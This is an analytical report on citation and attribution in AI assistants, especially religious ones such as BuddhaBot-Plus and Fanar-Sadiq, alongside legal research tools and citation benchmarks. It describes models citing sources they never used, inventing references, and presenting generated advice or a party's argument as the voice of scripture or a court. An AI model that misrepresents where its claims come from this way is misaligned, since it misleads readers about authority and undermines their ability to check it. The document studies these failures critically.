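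Because the developer supplied passage 2, software can confirm that it exists and open it for the reader. Nothing in this process checks that passage 2 supports the sentence. The model may give the wrong passage number, or write something from memory and cite whichever passage looks closest.

The size of the passages also matters. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen et al., 2023) divides its sources into 100-word passages, which people can check more easily than whole web pages. Even 100 words may be too many for a religious assistant, because commentaries often quote a verse and then explain it. A single passage can contain both, and the reader can't tell from the citation number which one the assistant's sentence relies on.

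### Copying a quotation by its position

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature for developers who build on Claude. Software splits each document into sentences, or keeps the blocks the developer has already divided it into. When Claude makes a claim, it can point to one or more of these pieces in a fixed format. Software then reads the pointer, copies the words from the document and returns them with their position, which is a character range in plain text, a page range in a PDF or a block number. Claude doesn't retype the quotation, so it can't alter the wording. Willison connects the feature with "Deterministic Quoting", Matt Yeung's name for a pattern that had been hard to build.

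According to Anthropic, the feature won't return a citation to a document or location that the developer did not supply. In an earlier edition of the documentation, Anthropic guaranteed "valid pointers" and reported that the feature chose the most relevant quotations more often than prompting alone did. These assurances cover the citations that appear, but Anthropic warns developers in the current documentation that some facts they extract from a document may come back without a citation.

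The copied words are also returned separately from Claude's own sentence. If Claude quotes a verse within that sentence, it generates the verse like the rest of the sentence and could get it wrong. To rule out misquotation, an assistant would have to show readers the copied text as the quotation.

This method offers a simple way to mark layers. Each citation includes its document's title, so a developer could title one document "Leviticus, primary text" and another "Rashi, commentary". This works only if the layers are in separate documents. In a PDF of the standard Talmud page, the Talmud and Rashi have the same page number, so a page citation doesn't show which one is being cited.

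### Finding sources afterwards

A model can also write the whole answer first. Another program then searches a collection for a passage resembling each sentence and attaches the best match. Developers can add this to almost any model, including one that answers from memory. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a more refined version, in which a small trained add-on for an 8-billion-parameter model supplies citations for answers that larger models wrote.

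The search guarantees that the passage exists. A further check can confirm that the passage supports the sentence, but neither step shows where the model got the claim.

### Training a model to name its sources

Some researchers train models to cite retrieved passages better, as in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024). The passages are still in the prompt, so software can still check the citation numbers.

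A more ambitious approach is to train the model to identify where it learned something. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Khalifa and colleagues give each training document an identifier, train the model to associate the identifier with the document's contents, and then train it to output the identifier when asked for a source. A program can look up the identifier, but the model still predicts it from its weights.

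Ordinary models are much better at identifying some sources than others. *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Adewumi, Habib and colleagues, 2024) tested whether three small open models could name the author of 400-word extracts from ten popular books. The best, Mixtral 8x7B, was right 74% of the time on average, and the worst 32%. Mixtral identified all 162 sampled extracts from *Great Expectations* but only 17 of the 162 from Tobias Smollett's *The Adventures of Roderick Random*. It attributed 141 of the Smollett extracts to other authors and named no one for four. These models are old, but the same risk of misattribution applies to minor commentators.

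An answer that names the right author can still contain an invented reference. One model correctly attributed an extract to Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, then placed it in a chapter called "The Pro and the Contra". That novel's chapters have no titles, and "Pro and Contra" is a part of *The Brothers Karamazov*. Adewumi and colleagues graded only the author's name, so the answer counted as correct.

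| Method | What software can certify | What still needs checking |
|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | The passage exists and was in the prompt | Whether it supports the sentence |
| Copying by position | The quoted words match the stored document | Whether they support the sentence, and any claim without a citation |
| Finding sources afterwards | The passage exists | Whether it supports the sentence, and where the claim came from |
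| Naming sources from memory | After a lookup, that the source exists | Whether it contains the claim, and where the claim came from |

### How ALCE scores citations

Gao and colleagues built ALCE, the first benchmark for scoring citations automatically. It has 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ASQA contains ambiguous factual questions, such as when the United States broke away from England. QAMPARI contains questions whose answers are lists, and ELI5 contains "how" and "why" questions from a Reddit forum. A system has to find passages in Wikipedia or a large web collection, write an answer and cite the passages.

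The scoring relies on an *entailment model*, a program that predicts whether a passage is enough to establish a sentence. *Citation recall* is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Each sentence scores 1 if its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 if they don't or if it has no citation.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that earn their place. A citation gets 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant. It is irrelevant if it meets two conditions:

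- the passage alone doesn't entail the sentence;
- the sentence's other citations still entail it without that passage.

Suppose an assistant answers the earlier question about online arguments in five sentences. Citations support four of them, and the advice to wait an hour has no citation. Recall is therefore 4/5, or 0.8. The four supported sentences have six citations in total. One is irrelevant, because the assistant added Sforno's comment to a sentence about Akiva that Rashi's comment already supports. Precision is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. If the assistant had also cited Leviticus for the advice about waiting, recall would stay the same but precision would fall to 5/7, or 0.71, because a citation on an unsupported sentence scores 0.

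Researchers often combine the two scores into F1, as in *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024). F1 is twice the product of the two scores divided by their sum, or about 0.82 in the first version of this example.

The table shows results for a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Correctness is the share of expected points that the answers contained.

| How ChatGPT answered | ASQA correctness | ASQA recall | ELI5 correctness | ELI5 recall |
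|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited while writing, from five passages | 40.4% | 73.6% | 12.0% | 51.1% |
| Same, choosing the best of four answers | 40.2% | 84.8% | 11.4% | 69.3% |
| Wrote from memory, with sources found afterwards | 38.3% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 15.5% |

On ELI5, the answers the model wrote from memory were the most correct but had the worst citations. Gao and colleagues read these answers and found that many were right but resembled none of the retrieved passages, so it was hard to find citations for them. Irrelevant passages also distracted the model when it wrote with them in view.

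Adding citations after an answer is written works better if the model has seen the passages. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Llama-3.1-70B's own citations reached 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision. An add-on that cited the same answers, with the original citations removed, reached 54.8% recall and 65.9% precision. The F1 scores were almost identical, at 59.7 and 59.8, but the add-on left more sentences without full support and added fewer useless citations. Either balance could be reasonable for a religious assistant.

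Human judges largely agreed with ALCE's entailment model. If their verdicts are taken as correct, the model was right 85% of the time on recall and 78% on precision. It can't detect partial support, so it may mark a citation as irrelevant when a person would find it useful. It also overrated a system that used ALCE's own recall score to choose the best of four answers. On a sample of ASQA answers, choosing this way raised automatic recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6.

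A system can get nearly perfect citation scores by returning the top search result as its answer and citing it, even if the answer isn't good. Gao and colleagues therefore score correctness and fluency as well. Researchers still build on the two citation scores, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) adapts them to sources that aren't only text.

### A commentator's view presented as scripture

Now suppose that two of the four supported sentences rely on a modern commentary. The commentary reads, "Leviticus 19:18 obliges us to be courteous to strangers online." The assistant makes the same claim in its own voice and cites the commentary. The cited passage entails the sentence, so recall is still 0.8 and precision still 0.83. The reader sees a biblical commandment with a source, and has to open the link and check the author to learn that a modern writer derived it.

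An entailment check can catch this error if the passage itself separates the source text from the commentary. Rashi's comment attributes the "fundamental principle" remark to Rabbi Akiva, so it doesn't support a sentence that credits the remark to Leviticus. The check can miss the error when commentators write confidently in the voice of the text, as preachers and study guide writers often do.

Correctly crediting a claim to a commentator could even lower the score. A hundred words from the middle of a book seldom name its author, so an entailment model given only those words can't confirm a sentence that begins "The commentator argues", although it would accept the same claim credited to Leviticus. To test whether an answer separates source text from commentary, an evaluator would have to store the author and layer of every passage and check that the sentence credits the claim to that author.

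### Grounding scores for newer models

FACTS Grounding runs a similar test on newer models, without requiring citations. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe its second version in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a request, and an instruction to use only the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge whether the document supports every claim in the answer that needs support, and one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. They also fail evasive answers, such as a summary of a company's results that mentions only "challenges". The score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

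Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% and OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%. By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). A newer model isn't always better at keeping to a document. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions answered from memory but five points lower on grounding.

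These figures look worse than they would if the judges scored each claim separately. If every answer made ten claims and each had an independent 97% chance of being grounded, only 74% of the answers would pass.

The judges also make many mistakes, so a lead of a point or two means little. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 answers, and the published rates imply that people rated 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded. GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers but wrongly failed 69 of the grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 33 and wrongly failed 42. A judge that passed every answer would have agreed with people more often than either model, but it would have caught none of the ungrounded answers.

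For an assistant that speaks for an authority, the choice of questions is a bigger limitation. The prompt writers had instructions to avoid requests that need expert knowledge or an interpretation of the author's intent, but people who consult a scripture or a philosopher often make such requests.

### Support without use

A source can support a claim that the model didn't take from it. In ALCE, ChatGPT wrote answers to ASQA questions from memory, without seeing any passages, and a program then searched for passages to cite. The program found full support for 26.7% of the sentences. Each of those citations gets full marks, although ChatGPT can't have used any of them to write the answers.

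The same thing can happen when the passages are in the prompt, because the model may produce a claim from its training and then cite a passage that fits. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat et al., 2024) calls this post-rationalisation and reports that up to 57% of citations in its experiment were unfaithful, meaning that the model did not genuinely rely on the cited document.

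This doesn't always matter. If an assistant picks up Sforno's reading of Leviticus from a sermon on the web and cites Sforno, the reader still learns correctly that Sforno held it. It matters more when the model has made up a ruling and then finds a verse that could be read as supporting it. The ruling is extrapolation, but the answer looks like an explanation of the verse. A developer can test for this by removing the verse or replacing it with an unrelated one. If the ruling stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the verse.

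### Legal research tools and the voice of the court

Lawyers also need to know who said what, and commercial legal assistants have faced a more demanding test than most religious ones. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) put more than 200 questions about American law to three tools that retrieve legal documents before answering, then checked whether each answer was correct and whether its sources supported it. An answer was *misgrounded* if it cited a source for an important claim that the source didn't support, and *ungrounded* if it cited no source for such a claim.

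Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or misgrounded, so a true statement of the law with the wrong case attached counted too. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on about 33%. Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on about 17%, but more than 60% of its responses were refusals or lacked sources. The companies have since changed their products, so these rates describe earlier versions.

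LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations. A link can open a real case and still mislead. A judgment usually sets out what each side argued before it gives the court's decision, and the tools sometimes credited a party's argument to the court. The judgment may contain the exact words quoted, but only the court's holding has legal force, and the court may have gone on to reject the argument. This is close to presenting commentary as the primary text, except that both are in the same document.

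A cited source can also be out of date. Lexis+ AI described the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, as current law, although the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in 2022. *Casey* supports the description of the test, so a checker that reads only the cited case would pass it.

Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, has tested Claude's citation feature for its assistant CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters said in Anthropic's launch post that its own citation system had been "really hard to build and maintain". Copying quotations from the source by position would stop a tool from inventing them, but a developer who wanted to separate the court's words from the parties' would first have to divide each judgment by speaker.

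### Author labels change what models cite

Distinguishing source text from commentary requires labels on the documents, and those labels can affect which source the model chooses. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024). They gave three models questions with a set of search results, only one of which contained the answer. They labelled each result as written by a human or by a language model, then repeated the test with the labels swapped.

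In the best-controlled version, people had written all the documents and only the labels varied. When the document with the answer had the human label and the rest had the AI label, an average of 57.4% of Llama 3's citations on one question set went to the right document. With the labels reversed, the figure was 45.7%. GPT-4's figure fell less, from 69.1% to 65.8%. Across all the models and question sets, swapping the labels changed citation precision or recall by 3 to 18 points, always in favour of documents with the human label. Precision and recall here measure whether a model cited the one right document, and they don't involve an entailment model.

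The answers changed much less. Llama 3's responses contained the expected answer 80.8% of the time with the favourable labels and 78.4% with the reversed ones. So a label can change the source a reader sees while leaving the claim almost the same.

Abolghasemi and colleagues used old models and didn't test religious rank or school of law. But an assistant could plausibly have a similar bias towards "Church council" over "parish newsletter", or towards "Qur'an" over "modern commentary". It would then cite the more prestigious text for a claim that only the less prestigious one makes. Developers could test for this the same way, by swapping the labels on a few hundred passages and counting how many citations change.

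### Lighthouse, an assistant for a civil rights archive

Lighthouse, from the University of South Carolina, sidesteps some of these problems by having people write certain answers in advance. It covers the papers of John Henry McCray, a Black newspaper publisher who co-founded the Progressive Democratic Party in 1944. Aydin and colleagues built three versions:

- a language model fine-tuned on the papers, which answers without giving sources;
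- a rule-based program, which matches a question to a stored answer that experts have approved and shows it with citations;
- a hybrid of an ordinary language model and the rule-based program.

In the hybrid, the language model drafts an answer. The system then estimates how risky the question is, using a list of sensitive words, and how confident it is in the draft. If the risk is low and the confidence is high, the user gets the draft. Otherwise the system uses the rule-based program. This design reserves the experts' work for the questions where a mistake would do the most harm, but it covers only what the experts anticipated.

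Aydin and colleagues compared the versions on 50 factual questions and 10 that called for judgement. The rule-based program and the hybrid did well on both sets, and the rule-based program did best on the factual one. That was to be expected, since the researchers had built the program from the evaluation questions. All six measures compared the wording of an answer with a reference answer, and none examined the citations. The evaluation therefore shows that stored answers come back reliably, but not how well Lighthouse handles new questions or whether its sources support what it tells people.

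The archive also contains errors, because its text comes from scanning software that often misread handwriting. Newer AI models produced more fluent transcripts but were less reliable on the names of people, organisations and places. Aydin and colleagues kept and cleaned the old transcripts because they preferred losing information to inventing it. A quotation copied exactly from such a transcript can still differ from the letter McCray received.

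For the questions that called for judgement, three history graduate students answered independently, a scholar combined their answers, and another expert rated the result. One question was whether McCray needed to organise the Progressive Democratic Party. One student answered "Yes" and another "Not necessary, but effective". In the short combined answer, the scholar wrote that it was essential to increasing Black political participation and didn't mention the disagreement. The expert gave this answer three out of five for accuracy and one for comprehensiveness. A longer version got five for accuracy, even though it mistakenly used the initials PDP for the South Carolina Democratic Party, which had shut Black voters out.

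Merging the students' answers turned commentary from identifiable people into a view that belonged to nobody in particular. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a problem for historians, who expect several perspectives on the same event, but they leave support for multiple perspectives to future work.

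## BuddhaBot-Plus: a scripture passage followed by a generated explanation

Lighthouse's rule-based program returns answers that experts approved in advance. The first BuddhaBot, which Seiji Kumagai and colleagues at Kyoto University announced in March 2021, also returned stored answers, taken from Buddhist scripture. Kumagai, a professor of Buddhist studies, started the project after a monk at Shoren-in, a Kyoto temple, asked how to stop the decline of Buddhism in Japan. In 2023 the group combined the bot with ChatGPT to make BuddhaBot-Plus, which shows a passage of scripture followed by a generated explanation.

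### A chatbot that could only quote

The first announcement, Kyoto University's *ブッダで悩みを解決、仏教対話 AI「ブッダボット」の開発* (2021), says that scholars compiled a list of questions and answers from the Suttanipata, which the group calls the oldest Buddhist scripture. They chose only teachings that modern readers could follow. The list grew from about 200 entries to more than 1,000 by October 2022, according to Kyoto University's *Development of Buddhist AI, AR, and VR*.

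The program chose an answer with Sentence-BERT, a model that matches sentences by meaning, much as the search step in RAG does. It returned the Buddha's answer from the closest match, word for word. It could not write its own sentences, so it could not invent a verse. At worst, it returned a stored line that did not fit the question.

The bot often gave answers that didn't match the question. The Suttanipata doesn't discuss job interviews or phone bills, but a matching program returns its closest entry even when nothing in the list is close, unless the developers set a minimum score. Buddhistdoor Global's *Buddhabot Further Progress Made on AI Enlightenment Software at Kyoto University* mentions mismatched questions and answers, as well as faulty grammar. The developers acknowledged the low accuracy and did not release the bot to the public, partly because a wrong answer might mislead someone.

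The 2021 announcement also suggested that answers unsuited to modern life might point to doctrines that Buddhists should revise. This inference is risky because the program is so inaccurate that an unhelpful answer may only mean it picked the wrong verse.

### The social-media example

Jiji Press' *AI “Buddhabot” answers questions with help from ChatGPT* (2023) gives an example in which a user tells BuddhaBot-Plus that they want to start using social media and asks what it thinks. The reply begins with the line "people who stick to nothing and have nothing extra are wonderful". ChatGPT's explanation begins with "This means" and contains three claims.

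| Claim in the explanation | Relation to the quoted phrase |
|---|---|
| Each person is free to decide whether to start using social media | Not in the phrase |
| It is important to have only necessary things | A fair paraphrase of "have nothing extra" |
| It is important not to cling to useless things | Weaker than "stick to nothing", since it leaves room for clinging to useful things |

Only the first claim answers the user's question, and the phrase doesn't support it. Someone could just as easily use the phrase to argue against social media, as one more thing to become attached to. The words "This means" present the model's advice as the meaning of the scripture.

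The phrase quoted in Jiji's example has no chapter or verse number, but it resembles the end of Dhammapada 421, which also appears in the Suttanipata. In that verse, the Buddha calls a person who owns nothing and clings to nothing a brahmin, the term for a member of the priestly class. In the Suttanipata, he is answering two young men who disagree about whether birth or conduct makes someone a brahmin. If this is the source, someone replaced "brahmin" with "wonderful person" for modern readers, which removed the argument about birth before ChatGPT added anything.

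Kyoto University's *仏教対話 AI の多様化に成功* (2023) gives the same sentence as a sample answer to "How can I become a wonderful person?" The sentence suits that question much better. The social media question probably just happened to be nearest to it.

### What the layout separates

According to Kyoto University's *仏教対話AI の進化* (2023), the explanation appears on screen in round brackets after the scripture. Like a Talmud page, but more simply, this layout separates the text from everything else. If software inserts the passage, the separation doesn't depend on ChatGPT labelling its own claims accurately. Readers who distrust the explanation can skip the bracketed text and read only the scripture.

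Inside the brackets, though, nothing separates commentary from extrapolation. The Niddesa, a commentary on parts of the Suttanipata, is old enough to belong to the Theravada canon. If ChatGPT repeated a reading from the Niddesa, it would appear in the same brackets as the advice about social media, and the reader could not look it up unless the source was named.

Choosing the passage is also interpretation, because different passages of scripture would lead to different advice. The Suttanipata advises people to speak only words that hurt neither themselves nor others, which would have led to advice on how to post. Another of its poems recommends wandering alone like a rhinoceros, which might have led the user to stay offline.

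Users don't see how much the scholars contributed to the scripture passage either. They wrote or adapted the questions, worked from the Pali, the language in which these texts survive, and had several specialists cross-check the entries. The Kyoto University release says that they tried to preserve the grammar and meaning of the Pali. This work probably makes the bot more reliable, but it also means that "word for word" refers to a Japanese text the team prepared. One sample answer tells people to trust the teaching and cross the torrent when times are hard. A well-known verse in the Suttanipata says that one crosses the flood by faith, but it answers the question of how to cross the flood and doesn't mention hard times.

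It is also unclear whether the newer systems always copy the stored words. The Japanese releases say that BuddhaBot-Plus presents the wording of scripture as its answer. Kyoto University's English-language *Development of Buddhist AI Humanoid Robot ‘Buddharoid’* (2026) instead says that responses are "first generated using phrases drawn from Buddhist scriptures". This may be a loose translation, but if ChatGPT does rewrite the passage, the system loses the protection against misquotation that an assistant such as Fanar-Sadiq keeps by copying verses from a database.

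### Bots for Shinran and Vasubandhu

In September 2023 the group added two bots based on later Buddhist teachers. ShinranBot uses the *Shoshinge*, a hymn by Shinran (1173–1263), who founded the Jodo Shinshu school in Japan. VasubandhuBot uses the *Abhidharmakosha*, a philosophical treatise by the fourth-century Indian monk Vasubandhu.

The developers gave ChatGPT these texts directly, without turning them into questions and answers, which made the bots much faster to build. In their diagram, ChatGPT generates both the answer and the additional explanation, so each response still has two parts, but the first is no longer a quotation. The samples below are paraphrased from the same Kyoto University release.

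| Question | BuddhaBot | ShinranBot | VasubandhuBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| How can I become a wonderful person? | Such a person clings to nothing and has nothing superfluous | Take refuge in Amida Buddha's light and vow, and sincerely chant his name | Analyse the elements of existence and extinguish the defilements |
| How can I make more friends? | Share, understand and support | Chant Amida's name, embody his compassion, and respect and try to understand others | Overcome ignorance, analyse the elements of existence, remove the defilements that cause conflict and build honest relationships |

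The answers are distinct, but it is hard to tell which parts come from the named teacher. Almost any adviser would recommend respect and honesty to someone who wants friends. ShinranBot recommends chanting in all four published samples, including as a way to become a wonderful person. A Jodo Shinshu teacher might object, because according to the *Shoshinge* faith alone settles a person's birth in Amida's Pure Land, and Shinran treated chanting as an expression of gratitude.

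These texts also report other people's views. The *Shoshinge* praises seven earlier masters for their teachings, including Vasubandhu. An answer from ShinranBot could therefore be Shinran's account of Vasubandhu's reading of a sutra, and a full label would need to name Shinran, Vasubandhu and the sutra. In the prose part of the *Abhidharmakosha*, Vasubandhu reports the positions of one school and often criticises them. A model given the whole work could credit Vasubandhu with a view he was criticising.

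The label "Vasubandhu" also doesn't show which period of his thought the bot draws on. Kyoto University describes him as a great exponent of Yogacara, a Mahayana philosophy, but by traditional accounts he wrote the *Abhidharmakosha* before he turned to Mahayana. Someone who asked the bot about Yogacara would be consulting the wrong book. The Dennett model had the same problem, because Dennett's views also changed.

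### More authors in the scripture slot

The group plans to add more works to BuddhaBot itself. Kyoto University's *Launch of BuddhaBot (Buddhist Dialogue AI) for Buddhist Communities Overseas Use* (2025) lists the *Theragatha* and *Therigatha*, poems attributed to early monks and nuns, and philosophical works including the *Abhidharmakosha*. If the bot displays a line from one of these where it displays the Buddha's words, readers will need the title and author to know whose words they are.

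The release also shows that such labels can be wrong. It calls the *Abhidharmakosha* a work of "Theravāda philosophy", but the treatise sets out the system of a different school, the Sarvastivada. The Japanese version, Kyoto University's *仏教対話AI ブッダボットの海外公開の開始*, uses a broader term that covers the early schools in general. If a developer copied the English label into the database, the software would attach the wrong school to every quotation from the treatise.

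The first part of the Protestant Catechism-Bot's answers already mixes scripture and commentary. Kyoto University's *Development of Christian AI* (2026) explains that the bot follows the BuddhaBot-Plus framework and selects the text it ranks as most relevant from the New Testament, Martin Luther's Small Catechism or the Westminster Shorter Catechism. Protestants regard the New Testament as scripture and the catechisms as human summaries of what scripture teaches, so readers should be able to tell which of them a passage comes from.

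### The trial in Bhutan

Kumagai's group held BuddhaBot-Plus back from general release in Japan. Jiji Press reported in 2023 that this was because the chatbot still sometimes produced false explanations. The group later agreed to a trial in Bhutan after the Central Monastic Body, which oversees the country's state-supported monks, officially requested one.

Between 100 and 200 monks were to try an English version and help write guidelines for its use. Asia News Network's *BuddhaBot* (2025) reports that the six-month test would start with students at institutions including Tango Buddhist College. The first trial run was under way by October 2025, according to Kyoto University's *Article on “BuddhaBot” Developed by Prof. Kumagai Published in Business Bhutan* (2025). All monks were to have access by March 2027 at the earliest, The Japan Times reported.

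A journalist from Japan's Kyodo News watched the bot in use in Thimphu, the capital, in late January 2026. Choten Dorji, a senior official of the monastic body, asked it how to stop feeling jealous. In the part of the answer that Kyodo quotes, the bot warned of suffering and recommended following the Dhammapada, purifying the mind and practising compassion. It named the scripture but quoted no verse, so a reader looking for the source would have to search all 423 verses. Kyodo may have left out a quotation that came before this part.

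In their release on the Christian bot, the developers warn that ChatGPT's supplementary explanations may contain hallucinations, and the Buddhist bot uses the same structure. Dorji, however, said that "BuddhaBot is truthful and never lies." If users believe this, putting the explanation in brackets won't make them any more careful with it.

### Buddharoid and the spoken answer

In February 2026 the group showed reporters Buddharoid, a humanoid robot that runs BuddhaBot-Plus. It is about 130 centimetres tall, walks slowly and presses its palms together in prayer. It recognises a spoken question, generates an answer and reads it out in a synthetic voice. Listeners can't hear round brackets, so speech needs another way to show where scripture ends.

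The published answers show no visible separation between scripture and explanation. Kyodo News' *Kyoto University develops AI monk robot equipped with Buddhist scriptures* reports that Kumagai asked the robot for advice about personal relationships at the unveiling. It replied in a single sentence that things would improve with "an inner balance" and some thought about how close one is to the other people. The advice may draw on scripture, but the sentence contains no reference, no phrase such as "the Buddha said" and no break between a quotation and an explanation.

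Another answer may have merged the passage and the explanation. Jiji Press' *FOCUS* (2026) reports that a monk asked the robot which Buddhist teachings society needs today, and it recommended those that lead people to avoid harming one another, keep to rules and quieten their minds. Dhammapada 185 contains a similar list, including not harming others, restraint under the monastic code and devotion to the higher mind. If the answer came from this verse, the robot turned a discipline for monks and nuns into advice for everyone. That is a reasonable application, but listeners who didn't know the verse could not have noticed the change.

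These are translated press reports, so the robot may have said more. But the technical description in Kyoto University's *仏教 AI ヒューマノイドロボット「ブッダロイド」の開発* (2026) mentions no pause, announcement or change of voice between the two parts either. According to the paper, the standard voice is a young man's and can be changed to another sex or age. So using one voice for scripture and another for the explanation would be an easy way to restore the separation. For now the group uses the robot only at events and doesn't sell it, and Kumagai wants it to work alongside monks first.

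### Does learning from scripture solve the source problem?

According to the 2025 English release on Bhutan, BuddhaBot-Plus "has learned original sources, thus solving the issue of information sources". The Japanese version says only that the bot also addresses the issue. In July 2023 the developers had credited the old BuddhaBot with solving it, and planned to use the two bots together so that each made up for the other's weaknesses. By February 2026 they said that BuddhaBot-Plus aimed to make its sources more transparent.

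The July 2023 version of the claim is the most accurate. If a program only returns stored sentences, its words can always be traced to an entry in its database. The same is true of the first part of a BuddhaBot-Plus answer, provided that software copies the passage. But according to the developers, BuddhaBot-Plus generates the explanation from OpenAI's large-scale language data, and adding sutras can't make that data a record of sources. In the social media example, ChatGPT added a claim that wasn't in the quoted phrase, even though the scripture was available.

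Readers need to be able to trace even the scripture passage to its source. A book title, verse number and translator's name would let them check the quotation, but none of the sample answers in the 2023 release includes these. The team could presumably add them without changing the model, since its scholars took the entries from known texts.

The developers list new interpretations of Buddhist thought among the benefits they expect from generated answers. To get that benefit, readers would have to know which interpretations are new, but the brackets don't distinguish them from readings that Buddhists have discussed for two thousand years.

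The group appears to have published no accuracy evaluation of any of its bots. A progress report in KAKEN, the Japanese database of government-funded research, says that ChatGPT greatly improved the accuracy of BuddhaBot's answers and that their quality far exceeded expectations, but it gives no figures or method. The releases up to March 2026 also report no results from the monks in Bhutan, who are well placed to judge whether a passage fits a question and whether the explanation follows from the passage.

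## Fanar-Sadiq: scripture copied from a database, rulings separated from evidence

Fanar-Sadiq, an Islamic assistant from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, is part of Fanar, Qatar's national AI platform. It also keeps stored scripture apart from generated explanation, and unlike the Kyoto bots, it has published test results. *Fanar-Sadiq* (Abbas, Ouzzani and colleagues, 2026) reports that it answers in Arabic and English and that people used it about 1.9 million times in less than a year. The Islamic websites IslamWeb and IslamOnline also use the assistant, according to *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a report on the whole platform.

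An ordinary RAG system handles every question the same way. Fanar-Sadiq first classifies each question and then sends it to a program built for that type. Some of these programs copy stored text or do arithmetic, and in others a language model writes the answer.

### Nine types of question

A small classifier checks whether a question is about Islam. If it is, a language model assigns it one of nine types: legal rulings, Qur'an retrieval, general Islamic knowledge, greetings, zakat (obligatory almsgiving), inheritance, supplications, the Islamic calendar or prayer times. The model also rates its own confidence from 0 to 1. If the rating is below 0.5, or the output is unusable, a simpler method compares the question with a stored numerical profile of each type and picks the closest. This method's confidence is 0.5 plus half the gap between the two highest similarity scores, so scores of 0.80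 and 0.70 give 0.55.

To test the classifier, Abbas and colleagues took 705 real questions from the system's chat interface and had three people label each one. They dropped five questions on which no two people agreed. The classifier was right on 90.1% of the other 700, so it put about 69 in the wrong category. GPT-5 was right on 89.3% and Gemini on 89.7%. The classifier's lead over GPT-5 is about six questions, so a good general model would sort questions about as well.

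### A question about a verse

Suppose someone asks what verse 2:275 of the Qur'an says. The classifier labels the question as Qur'an retrieval, and another classifier decides whether the user wants a particular verse, a whole surah (chapter), a statistic or an interpretation. For a particular verse, a program reads the surah and verse number from the question, checks that the verse exists, fetches it from a database and adds a link to it on quran.com. If the reference is invalid, the user gets an error message.

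The language model doesn't retype the verse, which rules out the kind of misquotation that the earlier Fanar model made in IslamicEval.

Verse 2:275 says that God has permitted trade and forbidden *riba*. The database holds the Arabic and an English translation, but translators disagree about how to translate *riba*. Pickthall uses "usury", while Sahih International uses "interest", a choice that nearly settles whether the verse applies to a modern bank. As with the verse from Leviticus, readers need to know which translation they are getting.

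The program can also copy the wrong verse. It accepts misspelt surah names if the best match scores above 0.6, and Al-Qalam and Al-Qamar differ by only two letters in English spelling. A typing error could therefore make it quote the wrong surah accurately, although the link would show which verse it quoted.

The tool for supplications (set prayers for particular occasions) is the simplest example of this design. A search shortlists up to five occasions. The language model then returns only the list numbers of those that fit the question, or "none", and software displays the stored Arabic, translation and reference. The first BuddhaBot worked in a similar way but apparently had no option to return "none".

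A small specialised model turns questions about whole surahs and statistics into database queries. On 62 real requests for verses, including verses matching some condition, it retrieved the right result every time. On 74 counting questions, it got 57 right without examples in the prompt and 70 right with five. The test compared the database results with those from reference queries written by GPT-5, and did not check the text shown to users. A language model then puts the result into ordinary sentences unless it is longer than 8,000 characters. If that model retypes a verse, it could get a word wrong, and the test would not detect the error.

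A different program handles questions about what 2:275 *means*. It retrieves relevant verses and supporting documents, and a separate interpretation agent (a language model with its own instructions) writes an explanation from them. The agent adds verse citations where it can identify the verse. These citations show which verse the agent is explaining, but not whether the explanation comes from a medieval commentator, a modern article or the model.

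### A question asking for a ruling

Now suppose the same person asks whether they may keep the interest on a savings account. The classifier labels this a request for a ruling, and a search retrieves up to 12 passages, each with its author, category, language and web address. The passages come from a collection that includes the Qur'an, hadith, classical legal works and modern fatwas. Published figures for the collection's size differ. Abbas and colleagues give more than 500,000 documents in one place and more than 50,000 in another, and *Fanar 2.0* gives over two million.

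A language model then writes the answer, under instructions to state the scope of the ruling, keep the ruling separate from the evidence, put a numbered tag on each piece of evidence and admit uncertainty when sources conflict. It can call the verse lookup for exact wording. According to *Fanar 2.0*, the answer has sections headed Ruling, Evidence, Explanation and Notes. After the model finishes, software matches each tag to a document and adds a block of references with links. In the published examples, tags beginning with Q mark verses and those beginning with C mark other evidence.

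Separating the ruling from the evidence is clearly better than presenting them as one undivided answer, because the user can see that 2:275 is the evidence and that the ruling on savings accounts is built on it. But dividing an answer into ruling and evidence is not the same as dividing it into primary text, commentary and extrapolation.

| Part of the answer | Who or what produces it | Layers it may contain |
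|---|---|---|
| Verse from the lookup | Software copies it | Primary text |
| Ruling | The model writes it | Commentary or extrapolation |
| Evidence | The model writes it, with verses from the lookup if it calls for them | Primary text and commentary |
| Explanation and notes | The model writes them | Commentary or extrapolation |
| References | Software builds them from the tags | The names of the sources |

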